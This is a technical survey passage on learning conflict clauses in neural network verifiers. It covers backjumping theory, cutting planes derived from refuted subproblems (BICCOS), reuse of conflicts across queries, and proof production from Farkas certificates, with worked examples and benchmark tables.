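A solver can use its search history to guide branching without learning clauses. According to *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025), Marabou's pseudo-impact heuristic keeps a moving average of how much earlier splits on each neuron changed the violation of the ReLU constraints. Swisa and Katz go further and train a reinforcement-learning agent on past searches. At each step the agent receives the neurons' bounds, phases and BaBSR scores, along with figures such as the search depth, and chooses both a neuron and a phase. On the collision-avoidance networks, the agent reduced Marabou's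 average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20%. It often chose the same split as the strongest hand-written heuristic and sometimes found a better one.

This result supports the view that branching matters, but it weakens the claim that branching is already good enough. Hand-written heuristics are some way from ideal on small networks, where they leave room for a 56% saving, and nobody knows how far from ideal they are on large networks.

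Other recent work changes the order in which subproblems are explored, rather than the order in which neurons are split. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, first explore the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speedups of up to 80 times and find that the method works particularly well on properties that turn out to be false. When a property is true, ordinary branch and bound must close every subproblem anyway, so the order saves little. Learned clauses would have to help with these proofs to be useful.

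### What the theory of backjumping proves

The claim that look-ahead makes look-back less useful is older than neural network verification. In 1996 Bessière and Régin conjectured that backjumping "becomes useless" for a constraint solver with strong propagation and a good variable ordering. Chen and van Beek, in *Conflict-Directed Backjumping Revisited* (2001), examined the claim for constraint satisfaction problems, in which variables take values from finite sets and constraints limit the combinations. They studied conflict-directed backjumping, in which the solver keeps a conflict set for each variable, made up of earlier variables that ruled out some of its values. When the solver reaches a dead end at a variable, it returns to the most recent variable in that variable's conflict set and skips the ones in between.

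Their first theorem is that, for any problem and any variable ordering used by the backjumping solver, there is an ordering with which plain backtracking, which only ever undoes the latest decision, visits no more nodes. For a problem without solutions, they build this ordering from a finished run of the backjumping solver. The variable from which the solver made its last jump, back to the root, goes first. Each of its values is followed by the variable whose backjump led to the rejection of that value, and the ordering continues in the same way down the tree. The skipped variables never appear, so plain backtracking has nothing to skip.

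The solver can construct the perfect ordering only in hindsight, from the backjumping run. Chen and van Beek acknowledge this but add that practical heuristics may approximate the ordering. A rule that picks the variable with the fewest remaining values tends to pick variables that conflict with past decisions, and the perfect ordering would put these early.

A small network in Swisa and Katz's paper illustrates both ordering and propagation. Its neurons n₁ and n₂ have inputs 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The output is n₂ − n₁, and the verifier checks whether it can be at most −0.5. If the verifier splits n₁ first, x₁ ≤ 0 on the inactive side. Then n₂ is also inactive and the output is 0, so one refutation rules out the whole side.

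Suppose it splits n₂ first. On the inactive side it must split n₁ as well, and it refutes the case in which both are inactive. Good conflict analysis would notice that n₂ played no part and learn that n₁ must be active. The clause makes up for the bad choice of order. But it has no work to do on the other side of the tree, because n₂ active means x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and this bound alone already makes n₁ active. (Swisa and Katz say that the verifier must split n₁ there too, but their own bound on x₁ rules that out.)

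Chen and van Beek's second main result compares propagation with backjumping. A problem is strongly k-consistent if every consistent assignment to fewer than k variables can be extended to any one other variable. A solver can enforce this property after each decision, though a larger k takes more work. A backjump straight from a dead end has level 1, and one that depends on earlier backjumps is one level above the highest of them. For the same problem and ordering, a solver that maintains strong k-consistency never visits more nodes than one that makes only backjumps of level k or lower, so stronger propagation makes the lower levels of backjumping redundant.

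For any fixed k, unlimited backjumping can still be exponentially better. Chen and van Beek's example combines two unrelated problems with no solution, one large and one small. Each has one more variable than there are values and requires all its variables to take different values. With an unlucky variable ordering, the propagating solver repeatedly reaches dead ends in the large problem and explores exponentially many combinations. The backjumping solver reaches the small problem, refutes it, and jumps straight back to the root. A different ordering of the same variables reverses the result.

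Neither theorem applies directly to α,β-CROWN. The ordering argument probably carries over if a refuted set of phases stays refuted when the verifier fixes more of them. This holds for exact bounds, but not always for bounds whose multipliers are only partly optimised. Bound propagation corresponds less closely to k-consistency. It has no particular k, because a single bound can rule out a combination of fifty phases and still miss a contradiction between two.

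A more serious limitation is that both theorems cover only backjumping, not the reuse of stored clauses in distant parts of the tree. Proof complexity gives a reason to expect this reuse to make a difference. For some families of formulas, every refutation by a search tree without learning is exponentially larger than the shortest refutation that can reuse derived clauses, so no branching order can close the gap. These results don't establish whether verification queries contain such cases.

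Chen and van Beek's experiments are also less favourable to the view than their theorems are. The researchers added backjumping to a solver that already maintained generalised arc consistency, which removes every value that some constraint cannot support. The versions with and without backjumping used the same code and dynamic ordering heuristics.

| Problems | Effect of adding backjumping |
|---|---|
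| Hard random problems | About 8 to 14% slower on average |
| Logistics planning, 30 instances | Faster on about a third; one fell from 6,268 to 28 seconds |
| Crossword construction, 100 instances | Little effect on about 85%; orders of magnitude faster on the rest |

The large gains came on hard, structured instances. On one planning problem, the solver without backjumping reached its 20-hour limit, while the solver with backjumping finished in about three minutes. An average over many easy instances could hide similar gains in network verification too.

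### Random formulas, industrial formulas and trained networks

SAT solving shows a similar division. Look-ahead solvers, such as march and kcnfs, test candidate variables at each node. They set a variable to true, run unit propagation, measure how much the formula shrinks, and then do the same with false. If one value leads to a contradiction, they fix the variable to the other. This closely resembles filtered smart branching, but uses unit propagation instead of a bound. Look-ahead solvers long matched and often beat CDCL on random unsatisfiable formulas, while CDCL has dominated on structured industrial ones.

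The usual explanation is that industrial formulas contain small groups of closely related variables. Conflicts recur in the same groups, so a short clause learned in one part of the search is useful in many others. Random formulas have no such groups. Their conflicts tend to involve many variables, so the learned clauses are long and time is better spent choosing good splits.

The analogy's claim about mechanism is that tighter propagation and better ordering leave less for look-back to do. Chen and van Beek prove versions of this under stated conditions, but its application to trained networks rests on argument. The suggestion that networks resemble random formulas has much weaker support. Long conflicts are plausible because each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron in the previous layer, usually a little on each. Ferrari and colleagues observe that individual splits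 become less effective in larger networks with many unstable neurons, which is consistent with long conflicts. But neither point is a measurement of how long conflicts are or how often they recur.

There are also signs of the opposite. Henriksen and Lomuscio mention an earlier verifier by Botoeva and colleagues that identifies binary relations between neurons. When such a relation connects two phases, it is equivalent to a two-literal clause, which is about as short as a useful clause can be. Training might produce many of these relations or hardly any, and the number could differ between a small control network and a large image classifier.

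## The view that conflicts are worth more as cutting planes, across queries or in proofs

A clause that NeuralSAT or Planet learns keeps one search away from phase combinations that the solver has already refuted. Even if tight bounds and good branching leave few such combinations, conflicts have other uses. A verifier can add a conflict to its relaxation as a linear inequality to tighten the bounds. It can reuse conflicts in later queries on the same network. It can also record the arithmetic behind each conflict and combine these records into a proof that another program can check.

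### From a clause to a cutting plane

A mixed-integer program (MIP) can encode a ReLU exactly. Each unstable neuron gets an indicator z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For an input c between l and u and an output d, the constraints are

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ uz, d ≤ c − l(1 − z).

With z = 1 they force d = c, and with z = 0 they force d = 0. The relaxation allows any value of z from 0 to 1, and eliminating z gives Ehlers's triangle again.

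Suppose a verifier has refuted a subproblem in which the neurons in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive. Every possible counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one neuron, so the number of matching phases is at most |P| + |N| − 1. An active neuron in P adds z to the count and a neuron in N adds 1 − z. After |N| cancels on both sides, this leaves

Σ zᵢ (over P) − Σ zᵢ (over N) ≤ |P| − 1.

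In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) derive cuts of this form from closed subproblems. Their method, BICCOS, extends α,β-CROWN.

The three clauses from the two-neuron network can be written as linear inequalities. The clause v₄ becomes z₄ ≥ 1, ¬v₄ ∨ v₃ becomes z₄ − z₃ ≤ 0, and ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄ becomes z₃ + z₄ ≤ 1. Adding the last two gives 2z₄ ≤ 1, so z₄ = 0 because it must be 0 or 1. This is the resolution step that earlier produced ¬v₄, carried out by addition and rounding. BICCOS merges pairs of cuts in the same way.

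The cut can do something the clause can't. A SAT solver has no use for ¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ until one of the two neurons is active and unit propagation can fix the other. The cut z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 can tighten a bound while both neurons are open. Suppose both inputs range from −2 to 2 and the proof needs d₁ + d₂ ≤ 3. If the relaxation lets both inputs reach 2 at once, the best bound without the cut is 4. With the cut,

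d₁ + d₂ ≤ 2z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 2,

and the verifier can close the subproblem without another split.

Bound propagation gets the same result with a multiplier, as it does for splits. Since 1 − z₁ − z₂ can't be negative where the cut holds, the verifier can add twice it to the expression it is maximising. The sum is 2 + (d₁ − 2z₁) + (d₂ − 2z₂), and neither bracket can exceed zero, so the maximum is at most 2.

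GCP-CROWN, an earlier extension of α,β-CROWN, handled arbitrary linear cuts with multipliers, but it took the cuts from a commercial MIP solver. Its formula also didn't account for indicators that a split had already fixed at 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues corrected the formula by treating these indicators as constants in the bound computation, so all subproblems can share one list of cuts unchanged.

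### How BICCOS makes its cuts useful

A cut taken unchanged from a closed subproblem does not help in the rest of the same search tree. Suppose the verifier splits n₁, then n₂, and refutes the case in which both are inactive. The cut is z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. On the other side of the first split, n₁ is active, so z₁ = 1 and the cut holds whether or not n₂ is active. In larger trees too, every other subproblem takes the opposite phase from the refuted path at some split, and that phase alone satisfies the cut. A trivial clause is useless in its own tree for the same reason.

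BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from the cut, which Zhou and colleagues call constraint strengthening. If n₁ is unnecessary in the example, the cut becomes z₂ ≥ 1, which also fixes n₂ as active in the other branch of the first split. The choice of neuron matters because a shortened cut can affect only subproblems that branched off the refuted path at one of the dropped splits. Dropping a split near the root lets the cut affect the largest part of the tree.

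To choose the neurons, BICCOS scores each split on the path by how much the lower bound improved when the verifier made it. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier, since the current bound relies on it, and drops the lowest-scoring of the rest. A zero multiplier doesn't prove that a split was irrelevant, so BICCOS then recomputes the bound without the dropped splits, using the cuts it already has. If the bound still proves the property, the shorter cut is valid. BICCOS can repeat this until the proof fails, but Zhou and colleagues ran only one round in their experiments, with the drop threshold at 50%, which removes at most about half of the neurons.

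BICCOS also changes the search order. α,β-CROWN tends to search depth-first to save memory, since the order makes little difference to ordinary branch and bound when the property is true. BICCOS searches breadth-first, because subproblems closed near the root have few splits and give short cutting planes.

Before the main search, BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees that split on different neurons, a step called multi-tree search. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and, even without strengthening, isn't automatically satisfied there. In the experiments, BICCOS runs this phase for five rounds, in each of which it splits the 50 most promising subproblems into 400 new ones. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

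Zhou and colleagues contrast their method with SAT-based verifiers. They correctly point out that a SAT solver uses a conflict only to exclude branches and can't tighten bounds with it. They also argue that CDCL can't take full advantage of the bounding method to shorten a conflict, because it works on a Boolean abstraction. That is too strong as a general claim, since Planet shortened its conflicts with an LP solver in 2017. Zhou and colleagues add that clauses from SAT-based verifiers would translate naturally into cuts, but they leave that translation for future work.

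### How much a long cut removes

In a cut over k neurons, each indicator is at a distance between 0 and 1 from its refuted phase. The cut removes exactly the points where these distances add up to less than 1. These points form a corner of the k-dimensional unit cube with volume 1/k!.

With two neurons the cut removes half of the square. With four it removes 1/24 of the cube, with eight 1/40,320, and with sixteen about 5 parts in 10¹⁴. The share of phase combinations that a clause excludes shrinks much more slowly, from one in four for two literals to one in 65,536 for sixteen. If a round of strengthening reduced a sixteen-neuron cut to eight neurons, the cut would remove about 500 million times more volume, but still only 1/40,320 of the cube.

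The volume a cut removes is only a rough guide to its effect on a bound. The bound depends on the worst point of the relaxation, so a cut that removes a small region containing this point helps more than one that removes a large region without it. The indicators are also tied to the neurons' inputs and outputs, so the relaxation doesn't fill the cube evenly. Splits also shorten cuts. If a subproblem has already fixed fourteen of a cut's sixteen neurons in their refuted phases, the cut acts on the other two like a two-neuron cut and removes half of the remaining square.

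A cut over sixteen neurons has an effect only if the relaxation's worst point lies, on average, less than 1/16 away from the refuted phases. A point with every indicator at 1/2, which is typical of the points that loose bounds permit, satisfies every cut over two or more neurons. Long cuts are therefore useful mainly deep in the tree, where unit propagation on the clause would soon apply anyway. To tighten bounds near the root, a verifier needs cuts with very few neurons, which explains why BICCOS puts so much effort into shortening cuts and looking for them early.

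### What the cuts achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on benchmarks from the verification competition and on seven small image classifiers, most of them trained to resist adversarial inputs. The table below shows the percentage of instances each configuration verified. All configurations used filtered smart branching and ran on the same hardware.

| Benchmark | No cuts | Cuts from a MIP solver | Cuts from conflicts | BICCOS, default |
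|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Depending on the size of the problem, the default setting may add multi-tree search and cuts from a MIP solver, so its results don't measure the value of conflicts alone. The fourth column is a better measure because there the verifier used only strengthened cuts from its own closed subproblems. It still verified more instances than the version without cuts on all ten benchmarks compared, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. On the MNIST network, it verified every instance with no known counterexample.

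These gains are modest, but they are improvements over a verifier that already had tight bounds and look-ahead branching, so they are better evidence for the value of conflicts than gains over a weaker verifier would be.

Cuts from a MIP solver did better than conflict cuts on some small networks, most clearly on oval22, but the MIP solver found no cuts on large networks. The networks in the last two rows have millions of parameters, and for networks of this kind CPLEX, the solver Zhou and colleagues used, couldn't solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds. Conflict cuts don't need a MIP solver, so the two sources of cuts complement each other.

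The evidence for multi-tree search is weaker than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They write that it "significantly boosts performance" and credit it with raising CIFAR CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%. In their own results, however, the default setting reached 54.5%, and multi-tree search reached 52.5%, compared with 52.0% without it. Across the ten benchmarks, adding multi-tree search improved two results, worsened four and left four unchanged.

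The number of subproblems fell on most benchmarks. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, the average dropped from about 63,800 without cuts to 18,600 with conflict cuts, of which there were 169 on average. On tinyimagenet-2024 it barely changed, from 907 to 903, and on CNN-A-Mix-4 it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600. Zhou and colleagues attribute such cases to the complexity of the models. Another possible reason is that the cuts let the verifier finish harder instances, which then entered the average.

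On hard instances, strengthening takes 3 to 20 seconds in total and multi-tree search takes another 2 to 10, so a short time limit can hide the benefit. The time for strengthening is a little uncertain as a guide, because Zhou and colleagues say in one place that it runs at every iteration and in another that it stops after the first 40.

They also compared the cuts with those of Venus2, a verifier that derives constraints from dependencies between neurons. To remove the GPU's effect from the comparison, they gave the BICCOS cuts to an ordinary MIP solver. The solver was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also splits on neurons to strengthen its programs. However, the cuts came from a BICCOS run that had already searched the problem.

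### Conflict analysis in mixed-integer programming

General MIP solvers, which also search by branch and bound over linear relaxations, faced the same choice long before. For years they simply discarded infeasible subproblems. Achterberg (2007), in *Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, adapted the SAT method to these solvers. A SAT conflict starts from a single failed clause, but an infeasible linear program may involve every constraint and every bound. Achterberg therefore used the multipliers that prove infeasibility to find a sufficient subset of the bounds, then traced those bounds back through an implication graph. Sandholm and Shields worked on a similar idea, called nogood learning, at about the same time.

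Achterberg found that conflict analysis greatly improved performance on particular models and did little harm on the rest. Chen and van Beek's experiments with backjumping showed a similar pattern.

Conflicts are easier to turn into cuts in ReLU verification than in a general MIP. There, a conflict can involve bounds on integer or continuous variables, and negating it then requires at least one of several bounds to hold, which no single linear inequality expresses. ReLU phases are binary, so every conflict over phases translates exactly into a cut.

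More recent work on MIP solvers moves further from clauses. In *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, Mexi and colleagues (2024) combine the linear constraints behind a conflict directly and round the result, instead of resolving clauses. The inequality they learn can be stronger than any clause from the same conflict. They report that the method reduced the solver SCIP's running time and tree size and increased the number of problems it solved.

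The cuts in BICCOS contain only phase indicators, although the underlying bounding method also accepts inequalities over the neurons' inputs and outputs. A conflict could in principle yield a statement such as "if n₁ is active, the output of n₂ is at most 0.3", which no clause over phases can express. Zhou and colleagues present their work as a bridge between nogood learning and cutting planes, but their method doesn't generate cuts of this kind.

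### Reusing conflicts in later queries

Users often run a series of queries on one network, for example trying different values of ε to find the largest for which an image classifier is robust. Most verifiers start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, keep the conflicts from earlier queries and reuse them wherever they are still valid.

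Validity depends on a relation they call refinement. Each query has an input region X and a region Y of undesired outputs. Query q₂ refines q₁ if both concern the same network, X₂ lies within X₁ and Y₂ lies within Y₁. If q₁ has no counterexample with a certain combination of phases, then neither does q₂, because any such counterexample would have its input in X₁ and its output in Y₁, and so would also be a counterexample for q₁ with the same phases. Every conflict of q₁ is therefore a conflict of q₂.

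The two-neuron network shows why it matters whether the input range shrinks or grows. With x₂ at most 2, the verifier learned ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄, and this clause stays valid if the range of x₂ shrinks. If x₂ can go up to 4, the clause is false, because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 makes both neurons active and gives x₅ = 0.5. The clause v₄ still holds, because an inactive x₄ gives x₅ ≤ −1 on any input. Refinement is therefore sufficient for reuse but not necessary, and a verifier that recorded which bounds each conflict relied on could sometimes keep more clauses.

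Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and used CaDiCaL to store the clauses. At each node of the search, Marabou first propagates bounds. If these don't settle the subproblem, CaDiCaL checks whether the current phases are consistent with the stored clauses. If they aren't, Marabou closes the subproblem. It also adds any phases that follow from the clauses as additional bounds.

The method doesn't try to shorten conflicts, so they may contain phases that the refutation didn't need. Such clauses have little or no value in the tree they come from, but they may help in a new query, which builds a new tree, as in multi-tree search. They can help even if the new search makes the same splits. If an earlier query refuted every leaf below some node, the clauses from those leaves together rule out the node, and CaDiCaL can detect this without Marabou reopening any of the leaves.

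Elsaleh and colleagues measured the effect on three tasks. The last column shows the average number of times per task that inherited clauses closed a subproblem or fixed a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robust ε, MNIST | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
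| Smallest explanation, traffic signs | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.14 | 2.3 |

In the robustness task, the procedure narrows down ε for each of 1,000 images, and a query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. Those earlier queries must have found a counterexample or timed out, because a proof at a larger ε would have made the query at the smaller ε unnecessary. The average speedup of 1.35 times therefore comes from partial refutations in searches that didn't end in a proof.

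The largest speedup, 1.92 times, came from splitting the input region. The queries check a neural certificate for a controller that docks a spacecraft. Marabou first tries a query for five seconds. If it times out, the procedure halves the widest input range and passes the conflicts to both halves, with more time for each. NeuralSAT's difficulty with conflicts that depend on one part of the input region doesn't arise here, because conflicts pass only from a region to its own parts. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 of the 680 queries because Marabou solved them without splitting. Each of these took at most a few seconds, so including them would barely change the overall speedup.

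The third task looks for an explanation, meaning a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Reusing conflicts made the final explanations only about 0.5% smaller. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that the method could reuse, and the averages cover just those 70. For about the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead because recording conflicts takes time. After that, reuse tended to shrink the explanations faster. Many queries free different sets of pixels, so they don't refine one another and can't share conflicts.

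The speedups are large given how rarely the inherited clauses intervened. In the input-splitting task, they intervened fewer than two times per task on average, yet the average time fell by 40 seconds. This is possible because a single intervention near the root can remove a large subtree. But Elsaleh and colleagues also gave Marabou a mechanism that keeps the encoded network between queries and changes only the input and output constraints. They don't say whether the version without conflict reuse has it too. If it doesn't, some of the saving comes from skipping repeated setup, not from conflicts.

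### Conflicts as steps in a proof

A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network. An UNSAT answer can't be checked that way, so users have to trust the verifier, and verifiers have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of verifiers has gaps, and one reason they give is unsound results, where a tool declared an instance safe although a counterexample existed. Users don't have to trust the verifier if it produces a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

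Marabou could produce proofs before it learned clauses. Such a proof repeats the search tree, with a Farkas certificate at each leaf and lemmas that justify the bounds Marabou derived from the ReLU function. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the PICID paper, builds a clause from the phases that each certificate relies on. Its stated aim was speed, and it reported a two- to threefold improvement over a similar approach.

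In the revised version, a 2026 tool paper named after PICID, the proof itself is the product. PICID writes it in Alethe, a format for SMT solvers in which every step names a rule and the earlier steps it uses. Clause learning gives this proof its structure. The refutation of the two-neuron network needs three arithmetic steps:

- If x₄ is inactive, x₅ + x₃ = −1. A counterexample needs x₅ > 0, and x₃ can't be negative, so this is impossible. The step proves v₄.
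- If x₄ is active and x₃ inactive, then with c₃ and c₄ as their inputs, 0.5c₄ − c₃ + (1 − x₁) = −0.5. No term on the left can be negative. The step proves ¬v₄ ∨ v₃.
- If both are active, x₅ + 1.5(1 − x₁) + 0.5(2 − x₂) = −0.5, and again no term on the left can be negative. The step proves ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄.

Two resolution steps then finish the proof, as in the background section. A checker only has to add up a few inequalities and apply resolution, and it needs no information about how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers.

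In PICID, CaDiCaL records its Boolean reasoning in LRAT, a standard format that lists which earlier clauses justify each new one, and Marabou supplies the multipliers for the arithmetic steps. Alethe has a rule for such steps, but it requires a coefficient for every inequality, while Marabou's certificates list multipliers only for the network's equations. Isac and colleagues prove that the missing coefficients follow from these multipliers. If a variable has a positive coefficient after the equations are combined, the proof adds its upper bound with the same weight; if the coefficient is negative, it adds the lower bound with the opposite weight. All variables then cancel, leaving a negative constant.

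The proof represents the ReLU as an assumption that exactly one of two sets of bounds holds, one for each phase. To show that the output equals the input when the input is at least 1, the proof first derives that such an input contradicts the inactive phase, then takes the required bound from the active phase. Some of these steps are the same for every lemma about a neuron, so the proof needs to contain them only once.

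Learned clauses can also make a proof shorter. A proof that follows the search tree may repeat the same arithmetic at many leaves, whereas a proof built from clauses can establish a clause once and reuse it. To extract a clause, PICID works backwards through the lemmas behind a conflict. During this analysis it also marks the lemmas that the refutation needs, and it can leave the others out of the proof.

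These benefits don't depend on whether clauses speed up the search, which may explain the new title, although Isac and colleagues give no reason for it. In the first version, they compared their method mainly with a Marabou from which they had removed parallel search and a method for tightening bounds, because neither supported proof production yet. Such restrictions put a verifier at a disadvantage against tools like α,β-CROWN, which can use any sound bound without justifying each step. Users who want checkable proofs may accept a slower search. The revised paper accordingly plots the number of UNSAT queries solved against the combined time for verification and proof checking.

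## Whether a short clause can be extracted cheaply from a numerical refutation

A SAT solver can read the reason for a conflict from its implication graph. A ReLU verifier refutes most subproblems with arithmetic, which doesn't directly show which splits the refutation depends on. The verifier can identify those splits afterwards by testing smaller sets, which usually means solving more linear programs, or it can identify them from records kept during the computation.

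A theory solver also needs reasons for the phases it infers, and in PICID Isac and colleagues build these reason clauses the same way as conflict clauses. A slow method of building clauses would therefore delay the search more often than once per closed subproblem.

### Testing smaller sets of splits

The trivial clause takes no work to extract, but it has one literal per split, so a subproblem under twenty splits gives a clause with twenty literals. Any more elaborate method tries to remove some of those literals.

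Planet shortens the clause by elastic filtering, which Ehlers adopted from earlier research on infeasible linear programs. It gives each neuron with a fixed phase a slack variable, the amount by which the solution may violate that phase's constraints. For a neuron with input c in its inactive phase, c ≤ 0 becomes c − s ≤ 0, with s ≥ 0. GLPK then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. Planet fixes the largest slack at zero, which restores that neuron's original constraints, and solves the program again. It repeats this until the program is infeasible. The phases whose constraints it has restored by then are enough for a contradiction, so the clause negates only those.

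This method takes k + 1 LP solves to extract a clause with k literals, in addition to the solve that found the conflict. It is therefore slowest on the conflicts that give the longest, and so least useful, clauses. The clause may also contain an unnecessary phase, because a phase made strict early can become superfluous once later ones are made strict too.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) also use elastic filtering in *DEEPCDCL* and found that it was often slow. They moved it to separate threads, which take refuted paths from a pool and return clauses while the search continues. These threads process only the most recent path, so a path may never get a clause shorter than the trivial one. Elastic filtering also couldn't explain some paths, because the linear program stayed feasible even with every phase enforced. Marabou had probably closed these paths using bounds tightened during the search,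 whereas the filtering starts from the initial constraints. They therefore added a binary search that enforces all the phases first and so discards such paths at once.

Another option is an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were removed. Gurobi can compute one, and Isac and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their own method in the first version of the PICID paper. A simple way to find an IIS is to drop constraints one at a time, re-solve the program each time, and restore a constraint if the program becomes feasible without it. If this procedure tests only the phases on a path with twenty splits, it takes twenty LP solves, however short the resulting clause is.

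SMT solvers usually avoid these extra solves by taking the explanation from the simplex calculation that found the contradiction. Ehlers considered this for Planet but thought it less suitable because the linear approximation of a network contains so many constraints that don't depend on phases. He cited the slow performance of Yices, which explains conflicts this way. This is weak evidence about the explanations themselves, because Yices, unlike Planet, also uses exact arithmetic.

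### Reading the phases from a Farkas certificate

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to keep the records it needs to explain a conflict without another LP solve. The records were meant for producing proofs, but the paper already suggested that the method could support clause learning. The simplex algorithm adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a weighted sum of the original ones. Marabou stores these weights. When an equation cannot be satisfied within the current bounds, its weights are the Farkas certificate.

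Marabou also stores a vector of weights for each tightened bound. Suppose c₁ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1, so c₁ is at least 1. If the neuron is active, its output f₁ equals c₁, so f₁ is also at least 1. For the bound on f₁, Marabou stores the weights that produce f₁ = x₁ − x₂, so the bound follows directly from those on x₁ and x₂. Each variable needs only two vectors, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, however many times Marabou tightens them. The records added 5.7% to the running time on average, although Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods for the test.

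As in PICID's proofs, the certificate combines the equations into a weighted sum of variables that should equal zero, and one bound on each variable shows that the sum stays below zero. The clause contains the negation of each split that produced one of these bounds, while bounds that belong to the query add nothing to it.

This requires writing both phases as bounds, but the active phase includes the equation f = c. Marabou therefore adds an auxiliary variable a = f − c, which is never negative, and writes the active phase as c ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0.

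### One refuted subproblem with three different clauses

An example from Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, is small enough to work through. The network has two inputs between 1 and 2, three ReLU neurons and an output y. With cᵢ and fᵢ as the input and output of neuron i, its equations are:

1. x₁ − x₂ − c₁ = 0
2. 2f₁ + c₂ = 0
3. f₁ − c₃ = 0
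4. f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0

Each neuron also has an equation fᵢ − cᵢ − aᵢ = 0. The query requires y ≤ −1, and c₂ and c₃ each have an upper bound of 1 before any split. Suppose the verifier has made neurons 2 and 3 inactive, which lowers both upper bounds to 0. The trivial clause is v₂ ∨ v₃.

Isac and colleagues refute this subproblem with the vector (0, 0, −1, −2), which multiplies equation 3 by −1 and equation 4 by −2. The sum is

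−f₁ + c₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

The outputs f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at least 0, c₃ is at most 0 and y is at most −1, so the left side is at most −2. Only the bound c₃ ≤ 0 comes from a split, so the clause is v₃, which is half the length of the trivial one.

But equation 4 is enough by itself. The vector (0, 0, 0, −1) gives

−f₂ − 2f₃ + y = 0,

whose left side is at most 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. This uses only the query's limit on y and the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. No phase is involved, so the clause is empty and the whole query is UNSAT.

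A third certificate depends on the other neuron instead. It adds equation 2, subtracts twice equation 3 and once equation 4, and adds twice f₃ − c₃ − a₃ = 0. This leaves c₂ − f₂ − 2a₃ + y = 0. The left side is at most −1, but only because neuron 2 is inactive.

| Certificate | Largest value of the left side | Phase it uses | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1, −2) | −2 | Neuron 3 inactive | v₃ |
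| Equation 2 and others | −1 | Neuron 2 inactive | v₂ |
| (0, 0, 0, −1) | −1 | None | Empty |

All three clauses are correct, but some are much more useful than others, and which one the verifier learns depends on the certificate its LP solver finds. The solver stops at the first contradiction and does not look for one with few phases. An IIS can also contain more phases than necessary. The constraints behind the third certificate form an IIS, because dropping any of them would make the rest feasible, yet they include a phase that another IIS omits. Elastic filtering does better here because it loosens only the phases, so its first program is already infeasible and it returns the empty clause.

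The example is artificial because an LP solver would have refuted this query before any split. In a real search, the verifier has already failed to refute the subproblem's parent, so the last split on the path is normally necessary. Any of the earlier splits may still be unnecessary.

### Lemmas and dense layers

Some bounds depend on the ReLU function as well as the linear equations. For example, if c₂ ≤ 0, the ReLU function makes f₂ equal to 0, but the equation f₂ − c₂ − a₂ = 0 alone would let f₂ be positive. Marabou records such a step as a lemma containing the starting bound, its certificate, and the new bound.

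When a certificate uses a bound from a lemma, PICID's algorithm examines the lemma's own certificate in the same way, adding literals for the splits it uses and continuing to the certificates of any earlier lemmas. Isac and colleagues number the lemmas in the order Marabou derives them. For each lemma, the algorithm considers only bounds older than the lemma, so it can't loop.

In the example, Marabou could have inferred that neuron 3 is inactive instead of deciding it. Equation 4 gives f₃ = (y − f₂)/2, which is at most −0.5, and c₃ ≤ 0 when neuron 3's output isn't positive. The certificate (0, 0, −1, −2) still uses c₃ ≤ 0, but the bound now comes from a lemma that depends only on the query. The algorithm then finds no split and returns the empty clause. The clause therefore also depends on whether the verifier tightens its bounds before it splits.

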